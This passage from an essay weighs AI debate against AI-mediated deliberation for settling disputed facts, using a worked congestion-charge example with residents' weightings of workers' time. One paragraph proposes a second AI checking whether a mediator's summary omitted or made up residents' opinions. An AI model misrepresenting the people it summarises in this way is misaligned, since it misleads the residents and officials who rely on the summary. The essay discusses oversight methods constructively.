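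This could reduce the amount of moral agreement the residents need. Suppose five residents give *w* values of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the original figures, the charge has a net benefit only if *w* is below 4/3, so two residents support it and three oppose it. If the debate establishes that only 500 low-paid workers would have to stop driving, rather than 2,000, the limit rises to about 5.3 and all five can support the charge. They still disagree about how much a poor worker's time matters, but they can decide on the charge without settling that. If the debate confirmed the original figures, they would at least know that their disagreement was about whether *w* is above or below 4/3.

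*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes a related combination, in which participants could challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes, and AI could help them find sources. A mediator like the Habermas Machine would then identify the notes with broad support and show them to the whole group. This would probably catch many simple mistakes. But people would still see only the corrections with broad support, so a group divided over the travel survey could end up with plenty of accurate notes and none on display, as the raters in Los Angeles did. A debate before a judge at least produces a ruling on the disputed claim, although the ruling may be wrong.

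The essay also suggests using debate to supervise the mediator. When a statement summarises 1,000 opinions, one AI system could defend it while another looked for opinions that the statement had left out or made up. Debate suits this task because the judge can check a disputed opinion against what the resident wrote. The debate would show whether the statement represented the residents' opinions accurately, but not whether those opinions were right.

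Experiments have tested parts of these combinations. Deliberative Polling presents competing arguments and expert answers before the final questionnaire, but without AI debaters rewarded for exposing errors. In the closest test with AI debaters, Carro and colleagues' experiment on obscure science, group discussion after a debate didn't make people more accurate. This result is consistent with leaving the facts to the debate. But the questions involved no values, so the experiment didn't test whether people deliberate better about how to weigh competing values once a debate has settled the facts.

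Residents may also refuse to treat the facts as settled. Those who oppose the charge would not welcome the panel's finding about low-paid drivers, and Liu and Moore's results suggest that they would trust it less for that reason. Others might accept the new number but raise *w* to keep their conclusion, much as participants in the death-penalty experiment changed their minds more about deterrence than about the penalty itself. The council could make such changes visible by asking residents to write down their values of *w* before they hear the result of the debate. Some residents might have a good reason to change *w*, though, such as learning during the discussion how losing half an hour a day affects someone who works two jobs.

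Someone must also decide which questions go to the debate. The answer to "How many low-paid workers drive in?" depends on what counts as low pay, even though the question seems plainly factual. There may be 500 such drivers if the council sets the limit at the minimum wage, and 2,000 if it sets the limit a little higher. Alice and Bob could each be right under a different definition, and choosing between the definitions is partly a decision about whose losses deserve extra weight. Residents would therefore need to deliberate about the definition before the debate as well as about the weights after it.
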